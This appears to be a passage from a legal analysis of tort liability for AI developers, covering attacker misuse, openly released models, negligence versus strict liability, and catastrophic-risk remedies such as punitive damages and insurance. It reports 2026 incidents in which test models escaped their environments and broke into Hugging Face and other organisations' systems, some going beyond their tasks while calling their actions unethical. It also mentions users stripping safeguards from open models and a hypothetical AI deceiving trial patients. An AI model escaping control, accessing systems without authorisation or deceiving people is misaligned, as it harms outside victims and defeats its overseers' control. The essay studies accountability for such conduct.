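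Even if a court recognised a duty, the company could argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to build a destructive computer worm. They think the developer could plausibly be liable, but they assume that the criminal could not have built the worm without the system, or with a system that had reasonably effective safeguards. In a real case, the two sides would dispute that assumption.

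The fertilizer decisions are discouraging on this point. The Third Circuit doubted that warnings to fertilizer sellers would have stopped such determined bombers. The Oklahoma plaintiffs alleged that the bombers could not have bought enough of any other suitable substance without arousing suspicion. They still lost, because Russell held that the crime was independent of ICI's sales, however useful the fertilizer had been.

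The company's argument that the attacker could have found help elsewhere depends on what the alternative was. If it was a textbook, the chat logs might show that the attacker had already read it and was stuck until the model helped. If it was a rival's equally careless model, the company has a real argument under the ordinary test of factual cause, because better safeguards would only have sent the attacker to the rival. But if courts accepted that argument every time, each careless company could excuse itself by pointing to the others. A court might turn to the rule that a person who fatally shoots someone already dying of another person's poison is still a cause of the death.

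Companies' own tests may partly weaken the argument that an attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. A finding that a model gives novices meaningful help implies that they could not easily get that help before. However, OpenAI's 2025 framework measured the help against tools available in 2021, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold and still offer only help that an attacker could get from a rival's newer model.

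### Openly released models

A developer that publishes its model's weights would have the fertilizer makers' best argument, since it has no control over users after the release. It could also cite Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), in which a worker was injured by a machine whose owner had altered its safety guard. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if the change was foreseeable. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, so the developer might escape liability under New York law even though that weakness made the release dangerous.

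New Jersey courts, by contrast, can hold a manufacturer liable for an alteration that was objectively foreseeable. Under that rule, the developer would have a weak defense, because people regularly strip the safeguards from open models. The comparison with fertilizer is also imperfect, because mixing in other chemicals created the explosive, while removing a filter only exposes an ability that the model already had.

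The victims' best claim would concern the company's decision to publish the model, especially if its own tests had shown that the model could help novices make weapons. A jury would have to weigh that danger against the benefits of open models, which researchers and security teams can inspect and adapt. The case would be much weaker if equally capable open models were already available.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

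Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for suing AI developers, including for misuse, partly because of how much it can cover. Besides the thefts and internal uses that product law may miss, he thinks negligence can cover models that a developer gives away, and developers that carelessly entrust a dangerous model to someone, even if the model has no defect.

His other main reason is that strict liability could keep useful models off the market, because developers do not collect all the benefits their models create. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model for finding software flaws saves other people $10 billion a year by preventing attacks, earns its developer $1 billion, and helps criminals do $3 billion of damage despite reasonable safeguards. The model does far more good than harm, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $2 billion a year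 and withdraw the model. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and keep selling it.

If the criminals did $15 billion of damage instead, the model would do more harm than good, but the developer would still earn its $1 billion unless a jury found that releasing the model was itself careless. Juries could find this, but they probably rarely would if the model were popular. Scholars who want strict liability for AI, such as Gabriel Weil, have a good point, because a developer that must pay for the harm has to consider it before every release.

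Carelessness is also hard to prove, because outsiders may not know which tests a company skipped or how its filter worked. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, courts should let a jury infer carelessness without further evidence. That would help plaintiffs if the model broke its developer's rules after a simple request. It would help much less if a skilled attacker deceived the model, since that is not clearly a malfunction.

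His argument about dangerous models without defects has also become harder to make in California since the Gilead decision. Victims there would be safer pleading that a weak filter was a defect.

Ramakrishnan accepts that fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and victims of an attack would depend on those disclosures to prove that it was foreseeable. He concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that government bodies or independent experts need to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

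### Which chatbot rulings would carry over

Legal rulings in the suicide suits could help victims of a mass attack, but findings about a particular conversation or death mostly could not.

| Possible result in a chatbot suit | Use after a mass attack |
|---|---|
| Companies that run chatbots owe the ordinary duty of care | Strong, unless the court limits the duty to vulnerable users |
| Refusal rules and filters are part of a chatbot's design | Strong, because a jury could then compare weapons filters |
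| A user's breach of the terms of use does not excuse the company | Useful, because it would show that banning weapons work on paper is not enough |
| A user's deliberate act does not excuse a company whose safeguards should have prevented it | Useful, but the company would answer with the fertilizer cases |
| Flattery or memory made GPT-4o defective | Almost none, unless the attack grew out of a delusion that the chatbot had reinforced |
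| Suicide was foreseeable from a user's messages | None on whether an attack was foreseeable |
| ChatGPT caused a particular death | None |

The wrongful-death suits could produce evidence that helps victims of a later attack, even if the verdicts do not. If the families obtain internal documents about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o or staffed its monitoring team, and those documents become public at a trial, lawyers for the later victims will know what to ask for. A memo about a rushed safety test would be most useful if the test had also covered weapons, or if the attacker had used the same model.

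## Harm done by AI systems that escape their developer's control

An AI company can blame the criminal who misused its model, but it has no such person to blame when its own system escapes and does damage. That ought to make the company easier to sue. However, victims of the escapes that companies have disclosed so far lost time, money and confidential data, which tort law protects much less readily than bodies and physical property.

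### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking skills reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests.

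On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general brought a separate case in November.

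LASST was not a victim of the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. Hugging Face may have good commercial reasons for that. OpenAI is one of its customers, and OpenAI's (2026) first statement admitting responsibility included thanks from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, for the two companies' collaboration. If escaped AI systems mostly damage technology companies that do business with the developer, few victims will sue, though a victim without such ties, such as a hospital, would have less reason to hold back.

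LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions against business practices that break other laws. It is not asking for damages. To sue under this law, LASST must show that it lost something itself, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public. That is probably enough, because the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023). A win would not establish a duty of care, since the claim depends mainly on a computer-crime statute, but it might establish that a company "causes" a break-in when its AI agents carry one out.

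### No sale, no user and no bodily injury

Adam Raine, a subscriber, died after months of using a product that OpenAI had released. Neither Hugging Face nor anyone else outside OpenAI was using the model that led the attack, because it was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The attack caused no physical injuries.

Some of these differences would help a plaintiff. OpenAI could not argue, as it did in the Raine case, that the victim broke its terms of use, or that a user's own decision caused the harm. It would also be hard to describe breaking into a server as protected speech. Factual cause would be fairly easy to prove, because OpenAI has logs of the agents' actions and has published an account of them. But without a sale, a consumer or a physical injury, most of the legal theories in the chatbot suits do not apply.

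### Negligence in running the tests

The simplest claim is that OpenAI ran a dangerous experiment carelessly. Section 1714, California's general duty of care, covers experiments as well as products, and the Gilead decision should not block this claim because no customer was using a product. Judge Conway's reasoning in Garcia's case also supports a duty here. She found a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and a company has more control over a model in its own laboratory than over one it has released.

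OpenAI would have trouble calling the risk unforeseeable, since the test was meant to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. For this claim, though, only losses of control that OpenAI knew about before July would count.

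On breach, OpenAI deliberately left off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with attacks. That decision is defensible on its own, because testers learn little about how dangerous a model could be if it refuses to attack anything. But safety then depended on isolating and monitoring the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the company resumed the tests.

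Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI says it discovered the breach through an internal alert on July 19, while California says OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

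OpenAI's best defense is that its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which even a careful company could not have fixed. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could find such flaws, so it had more reason than most companies to plan for one.

Anthropic, by contrast, blamed a misconfiguration that left some of its test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no access. A jury can understand such a mistake without much expert help, but a plaintiff would also want evidence that Anthropic ignored warning signs, as OpenAI allegedly did.

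### The economic loss rule

Even strong evidence of carelessness may not be enough to win a negligence suit. The economic loss rule, which defeated local businesses' claims after the Los Angeles gas leak, generally bars negligence claims for financial losses that do not follow from an injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. Hugging Face's losses were probably of this type, such as the cost of investigating the break-in and replacing credentials.

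Hugging Face might argue that tampering with data is property damage. Courts have split on a similar question in insurance disputes. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a power cut had physically damaged computers by wiping their programming. Three years later a California appeals court held that a lost database was not a physical loss, because information has no material existence. Both cases concerned the wording of insurance policies, but the California decision is still discouraging for Hugging Face.

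Plaintiffs who have a special relationship with the defendant are an exception. In J'Aire v. Gregory (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor for business it lost because of slow work on its premises, largely because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant. An organisation that an AI system happens to attack has no such relationship with the developer.

The rule would produce odd results in a more serious escape. Suppose an AI system shut down a hospital's network for a day:

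- The family of a patient who died because doctors could not see her records could rely on the ordinary duty of care.
- If the shutdown also ruined equipment, the hospital could claim for that, and probably for income it lost as a result.
- A laboratory that tests samples for the hospital, and lost a day's work, would probably get nothing.

California alleges that OpenAI's agents reached some organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is uncertain whether the people in those records could recover damages for negligence, because courts disagree about when the exposure of such data is an injury that the law will compensate.

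### Trespass to property

Trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with movable property, has applied to computers since the 1990s. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former Intel employee sent emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff. Intel said the emails wasted its time, but the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the tort requires damage to the computer system or its functioning. Hugging Face has a better case than Intel had, because the agents ran their own programs on dozens of its servers, but it would still need to show that those programs slowed or disrupted the servers.

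Trespass also requires that the defendant intend the contact with the property or know that contact is substantially certain, though it need not intend harm. OpenAI meant to keep its models away from other people's computers, so this claim would probably fail unless a court attributed the agents' purposes to the company.

### Computer-crime law

Computer-crime statutes avoid the economic loss rule. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of a break-in sue for what it cost them to respond, though they must usually show a loss of at least $5,000. California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code, gives the owner of a hacked computer a civil claim. But legislators wrote both laws with human hackers in mind.

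Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless enough to violate the federal law's provision on recklessly causing damage. However, that provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and then recklessly damages it, so recklessness about the access itself is not enough.

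Their two precedents share a weakness, since both defendants meant their code to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in. In United States v. Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through thousands of computers and done more damage than he intended. In Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a court let a suit continue over a software update that Porsche had sent to customers' cars. The federal act also rules out civil suits over the negligent design of software, which is close to what a victim of an escaped model would allege. No court has yet decided how the act applies to an autonomous AI system.

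California's hacking statute requires a defendant to act "knowingly". Cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins raised this requirement as a difficulty in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It also relies on a new California law that bars defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, but barring that defense does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly.

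In federal law, willful blindness means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. OpenAI says that one team saw the warning signs and another did not grasp them. That is a decent answer to that charge, but it comes close to admitting carelessness. LASST would need evidence that someone who restarted the tests in July expected the agents to get into other people's systems.

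Another approach is to treat the agents' knowledge as the company's. LASST's complaint cites an investigation by METR, an AI research nonprofit, which found that some agents had described their actions as "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to complete an assignment, OpenAI might be liable under respondeat superior, which holds employers responsible for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

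Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies part of that rule to AI agents. An employer generally remains liable if a driver makes a small detour, but not if the driver abandons the job for a personal trip, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao wants courts to read an agent's logs to find where it departed from its authorised task. The Hugging Face attack looks more like a detour, because the agents were still trying to get credit for the problems OpenAI had set them. But some had gone well beyond their own tasks to help the group, which OpenAI could argue was a frolic.

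This theory would supply the missing intent, but courts would have to treat software as capable of committing a wrong. Ramakrishnan opposes making vicarious liability, the wider category that includes respondeat superior, the main basis for suing AI developers. Unless courts accept the theory, a company that carelessly lets an agent cause purely financial losses may owe nothing, because negligence law usually doesn't cover such losses and the computer-crime statutes, which do, require more than carelessness.

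### Product liability

Product claims are the weakest of the established theories. Strict liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI had not distributed the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, also took part, but in a test version with weaker safeguards than customers get. California's extension of strict liability to bystanders would not help plaintiffs, because it protects people hurt by products already on the market. Strict liability also has not covered purely financial losses since Seely v. White Motor.

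The position would change if a released agent escaped its user's control and damaged a stranger's computers. The stranger could then rely on the sale of the agent and argue that it was defective, but that claim would require proof of physical damage.

### Treating bad behaviour as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan wants to fill the gap by developing negligence law. He proposes a wider duty for AI agents that behave like criminals, which would clearly cover a break-in. A human hacker would have to compensate Hugging Face for its financial losses, and under this proposal so would a developer that carelessly let its model do the same thing.

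Ramakrishnan's proposal that juries may infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions comes from the malfunction doctrine in product law. If the steering on a nearly new car locks on a straight road, a jury may infer that the car was defective even if the crash destroyed the evidence and nobody can identify the faulty part. He would allow a similar inference about an AI developer when its model does something closely comparable to an intentional tort or a crime, or when it clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.

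The company could still show that it had isolated the model properly and monitored it closely, and jurors who believed that should find for the company. Ramakrishnan's proposal is therefore less drastic than strict liability, which would make such evidence irrelevant.

Gladys Escola used a similar inference against Coca-Cola, but the rule she relied on applies only to accidents that seldom happen without carelessness. Nobody knows how often a careful developer's model escapes, so judges might refuse to apply the rule to AI. Ramakrishnan's version avoids this problem because it depends on how the model behaved. Lior, who supports a narrow duty to report dangerous users, similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

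Unlike running a red light, however, an AI system's escape is unfamiliar. OpenAI has complained that California's suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company faces. If that is true, an escape is weaker evidence that OpenAI was more careless than its competitors. OpenAI could still have been careless, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios on board, although few tug companies had them.

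A more serious objection, which Justice Traynor raised in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, is that such an inference of negligence comes close to strict liability. Jurors who have just heard that a swarm of AI agents broke into a hospital may give little attention to the developer's safety procedures.

The doctrine would also be hard to apply when a company has asked its model to behave like a criminal. OpenAI's agents were supposed to attack test targets, which did not include Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised this, so their conduct is fairly easy to compare with a crime. But if Anthropic's models mistook the real organisations' systems for part of the exercise, a human who made the same mistake might have committed no crime. A plaintiff would then have to argue that the models failed to meet expectations of safe performance.

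Hugging Face hardly needs the doctrine, because OpenAI has published so much about what went wrong. The doctrine would matter much more against a company that had published nothing. It would allow such a case to reach a jury, which would reduce the legal advantage of staying silent, one of Ramakrishnan's main worries about lawsuits.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Other scholars would make the company's care irrelevant. Since Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, courts have held people strictly liable for harm from certain unusually hazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not a matter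 of common usage. California courts generally use an older list of six factors, and judges need not find all of them:

- **A high degree of risk to people, land or movable property.** The July attack did little or no physical damage, but the same skills used against a power company could do a great deal.
- **A likelihood that the resulting harm will be great.** Plaintiffs could quote AI companies' own warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control.
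- **Inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care.** This would probably be the most contested factor.
- **Whether the activity is uncommon.** Millions of people use chatbots, but very few companies test unreleased models with the safeguards off.
- **Whether it is inappropriate to the place.** This factor matters for a dynamite store in a city, but an AI system connected to the internet can do damage from anywhere.
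- **Whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.** Developers would point to medicine, science and computer security.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that AI companies' own descriptions of their technology show that it is ultrahazardous. The companies describe models that are rapidly getting better at hacking and guardrails that will always be imperfect, so some risk remains whatever they do. He adds that strict liability would spare judges and juries from studying current AI research to decide what reasonable care requires. He would also let a victim collect full damages from either the company hosting a model or the person using it.

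Gabriel Weil has argued for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Renee Henson, another legal scholar, defends strict liability for catastrophic harms caused by AI models. The testing of dangerous models would be easier to classify as abnormally dangerous than AI in general. In a rough precedent, Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion (1967), a California appeals court treated the test-firing of a large rocket motor as an ultrahazardous activity after the vibrations allegedly damaged a neighbour's water supply.

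The July attack is a poor example for Porcaro's argument, although he calls it a perfect one. He points out that OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and didn't notice the breach for nearly a week. Those facts suggest the company was careless, but strict liability is for dangers that remain even when a company is careful. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak from a railway tank car, because careful maintenance could have prevented it. OpenAI could likewise argue that better isolation and monitoring could have prevented the breach. A plaintiff would need to show that models can escape even from well-run tests, and independent safety researchers might testify to that.

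Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this category for risks of physical harm. He thinks they might extend it, especially when a cyberattack has physical consequences. Until they do, strict liability would not help Hugging Face recover its financial losses.

Judges may also be reluctant to discourage useful work. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan makes the related point that developers do not collect all the benefits they create, which applies especially to testing. Suppose each test has a 1% chance, despite every reasonable precaution, of doing $20 million of damage to outsiders, an average of $200,000 per test. A strictly liable company would skip any test worth less than $200,000 to it. That is the right choice if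 nobody else benefits, but it could be a mistake if the test would reveal a danger in time to protect the public. These numbers are invented, but the OpenAI test that went wrong had a similar potential public benefit, because it was meant partly to determine what safeguards the company's models needed.

Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care in each test owes no damages however many tests it runs, so it has too little reason to consider whether it needs them all. This is a good argument for strict liability, and it would be stronger if escapes kept happening at companies that had taken the obvious precautions. Judges also decide which activities are abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability, so one appellate decision could cover a whole class of tests.

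### What the chatbot suits would add

A ruling that the general duty of care applies to AI companies would help people harmed by an escaped AI system, particularly if the court based it on the company's ability to foresee and control the danger. A ruling based on the vulnerability of young subscribers would not help them. The families' arguments about product status, flattery and suicide would be largely irrelevant to an escape case.

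The chatbot suits could also affect how courts treat a model's conduct. The families present ChatGPT's replies as the result of OpenAI's decisions about training, instructions and monitoring. If a court accepts that, a developer will find it harder to blame a break-in on the agent alone. A plaintiff could ask why the company trained the agent to persist whatever the consequences, or let it keep running after the first signs of trouble. This argument goes less far than treating the model as an employee, and it would not establish the intent that trespass and computer-crime law require.

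Evidence of what OpenAI knew may be even more useful. The families accuse OpenAI of rushing safety tests and overruling its safety staff, and LASST makes a similar accusation about the escaped agents. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew the agents were running without proper safeguards. California's rules of evidence would stop a plaintiff from using a rushed test in 2024 just to suggest that OpenAI tends to be careless. But a plaintiff could use documents from the chatbot suits to show that managers knew their monitoring was weak, if the same people or systems were still responsible in 2026.

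Those documents would be most useful to someone physically injured by an escaped system. A company with only financial losses could prove that OpenAI knew of the risk and was careless anyway, and still lose its negligence claim under the economic loss rule.

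## Losses too large to pay and risks that have injured no one

Even if a state's highest court ruled that AI companies owe a duty of care to everyone their models endanger, two limits would remain. Nobody can win a negligence claim until somebody is hurt, or collect more than the company and its insurers have. Neither limit affects the Raines, whose son died and whose damages OpenAI could pay, but both are serious when the risk is a catastrophe.

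### A danger that has hurt nobody yet

Because negligence requires an actual injury, a lab that skips its safety tests commits no tort if nothing goes wrong. Courts make a few exceptions. In Potter v. Firestone (1993), the California Supreme Court allowed people to recover the cost of medical monitoring before they had developed cancer, but they had already drunk well water contaminated by a dump.

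Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar living in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in 2025 over a risk that had not yet hurt him. His Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, describes the case, which included claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. One was to keep its abandoned promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research.

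OpenAI replied that Hunt had not suffered a sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. The judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, the concrete personal injury that federal courts require to hear a case, but allowed Hunt to amend most of his claims (Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025)). State courts can be less strict about standing, but his negligence claim would have failed there too.

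### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything a court orders it to pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains how this weakens the incentive to avoid causing harm. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 like one that would cost $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. They therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

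In a hypothetical example, a $5 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $20 trillion AI disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. It prevents an average of $10 billion in harm, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion. Even if it is always held liable, the precaution reduces its expected payout only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so it declines to spend the $5 billion.

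Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful defendant then owes nothing. In the example, the precaution would save the company the full $1 billion, which is still far too little to justify taking it. The precaution would be worth its cost to the company only if the company were worth more than $5 trillion under negligence, or more than $10 trillion under strict liability.

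Actual negligence law could be even weaker. Because the precaution only halves the risk, victims relying on the statistics would fail to prove factual cause, and the company would owe nothing. Most families in the crisis-counselling example would fail for the same reason.

The people who run AI labs may need the threat of lawsuits to be careful enough about extinction, even though they would die too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, made this argument in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He imagined a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use, the risk to eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, while the expected profit is $50 billion. The gamble is attractive to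 the company even though it is bad for the world. If the people in charge don't believe in the risk, however, better incentives won't change much.

### Weil's remedy

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes charging companies for those risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

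Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, and they fall ill and sue. The company compensates them in the ordinary way. But the case also shows that the company deployed a system that would deceive people, without being able to rule out a far worse failure. Weil would add punitive damages for that larger risk, judging the risk by what a reasonable developer should have known when it trained and deployed the system.

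*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of disaster. If halving one halves the other, it equals 1. If halving the injury cuts the disaster risk by only 10%, it equals 0.2.
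- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable injuries.

In the trillion-dollar company's case, N is about $20 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it. If the company expects to cause $100 million of ordinary harm, a typical plaintiff who lost $10 million would receive a tenth of N, or $2 billion without the precaution. Across all plaintiffs, the precaution would save the company $10 billion in punitive damages, so the company would now spend the $5 billion.

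This works only if near misses are reasonably common. Because the formula divides by expected harm, rarer near misses require larger awards. If only one such company in ten had a near miss, that company would owe $200 billion. If only one in a hundred did, the award would be $2 trillion, which is more than the company is worth, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He told Filan that a company's expectation of paying matters more than the number of actual cases.

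The second part of his remedy is compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could deploy it only after buying that much cover. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil described requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurance requirement is also his answer to developers who do not believe in the risk, since they would have to persuade an insurer with its own money at stake that the risk is low.

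Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His best argument is that regulators have to know which precautions to require, and at present even the labs don't fully know what would make their systems safe. Liability leaves the labs to work out which precautions they need. But juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

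### A chatbot death as a near miss

Weil's test is whether the precautions that would have prevented the harm in a lawsuit would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. In Adam Raine's case, they mostly would not have. A strict refusal rule on self-harm, a working transfer to a counsellor or a less flattering chatbot might have saved him, but none of these would make it harder for someone to design a pathogen or for a model to break out of a test environment.

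The Raines' theory makes their case a weaker warning shot. In the clinical trial, the system did something its developer never wanted. The Raines say ChatGPT functioned as designed, so on their theory the death shows bad priorities at OpenAI but little about whether the company can control its models. The case's best link to larger risks is OpenAI's monitoring. If the company ignored hundreds of flagged messages from one boy, it might also ignore flagged messages from someone planning an attack.

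Other cases fit Weil's idea better. Jane Doe says OpenAI closed her stalker's account after it was flagged for mass-casualty weapons, then restored it a day later. Better review of such accounts could plausibly have prevented her injuries and lowered the risk of a mass-casualty attack. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits even better, but Hugging Face has not sued.

The formula compares each injury with the average injury, so if suicides were the only compensable harm a model caused, the families would collect all of N, however weak the link between the suicides and catastrophe. The company could also avoid these awards by preventing suicides without reducing the larger danger. Weil's principle is that the awards belong only in cases correlated with uninsurable risk. That would exclude most chatbot deaths, and a court would have to apply the principle before using the formula.

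### Limits on punitive damages

Under current law, even a well-chosen case would produce an award far below the one Weil proposes. Plaintiffs usually have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Someone hurt by a lab that was merely careless would get none.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. If each of the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI won $10 million in compensation and nine times as much in punitive damages, the punitive awards would total about $3 billion, less than a sixth of the $20 billion in the example. The K.G.M. jury, which found malice, awarded punitive damages equal to the compensation.

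Plaintiffs have one helpful precedent, TXO Production v. Alliance Resources (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court explained that potential harm can justify a larger award in this way only if it threatened the plaintiff. Jurors may treat danger to others as a sign of how bad the conduct was, but they may not punish the company for harming people outside the case. Weil's proposed award is based almost entirely on danger to people outside the case.

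*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also makes the due-process objection, and adds that such awards would send companies a noisy signal about what to fix. The paper is right that the change would be drastic. Weil told Filan that courts will probably not make it, since they had not followed a similar proposal by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, who have far more prestige than he does. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving companies notice. California would have another obstacle. Its Supreme Court held in PPG Industries v. Transamerica (1999) that companies cannot insure against punitive damages, so insurers there would have no reason to price the risk that Weil wants them to watch.

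### What insurers would cover in 2026

The insurance requirement works only if someone is willing to sell the policy. Weil told Filan that policies top out at around $10 billion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover. The hypothetical disaster would cost a thousand times that.

In 2026 many insurers were moving away from AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses from ISO, which drafts policy wording for American insurers:

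| Clause | What it removes from a business's liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part covering products and completed work |

A company whose policy contains the first or third clause could lose its cover for a chatbot death. Insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but a lawyer quoted by Jergler said nobody would know how widely insurers had adopted them until policies came up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

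Insurers have had few claims on which to base prices. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policy to help build a market for AI insurance.

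Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its insurance might not be enough for a catastrophic AI incident and that there may be no single insurer able to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

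Weil would start with a low estimate of how much risk is insurable and raise it when a company proves it can buy more coverage. Punitive damages would account for any risk above that estimate. In the 2026 market, that would be nearly all catastrophic risk, and punitive damages are the part of his plan that courts are least likely to accept.

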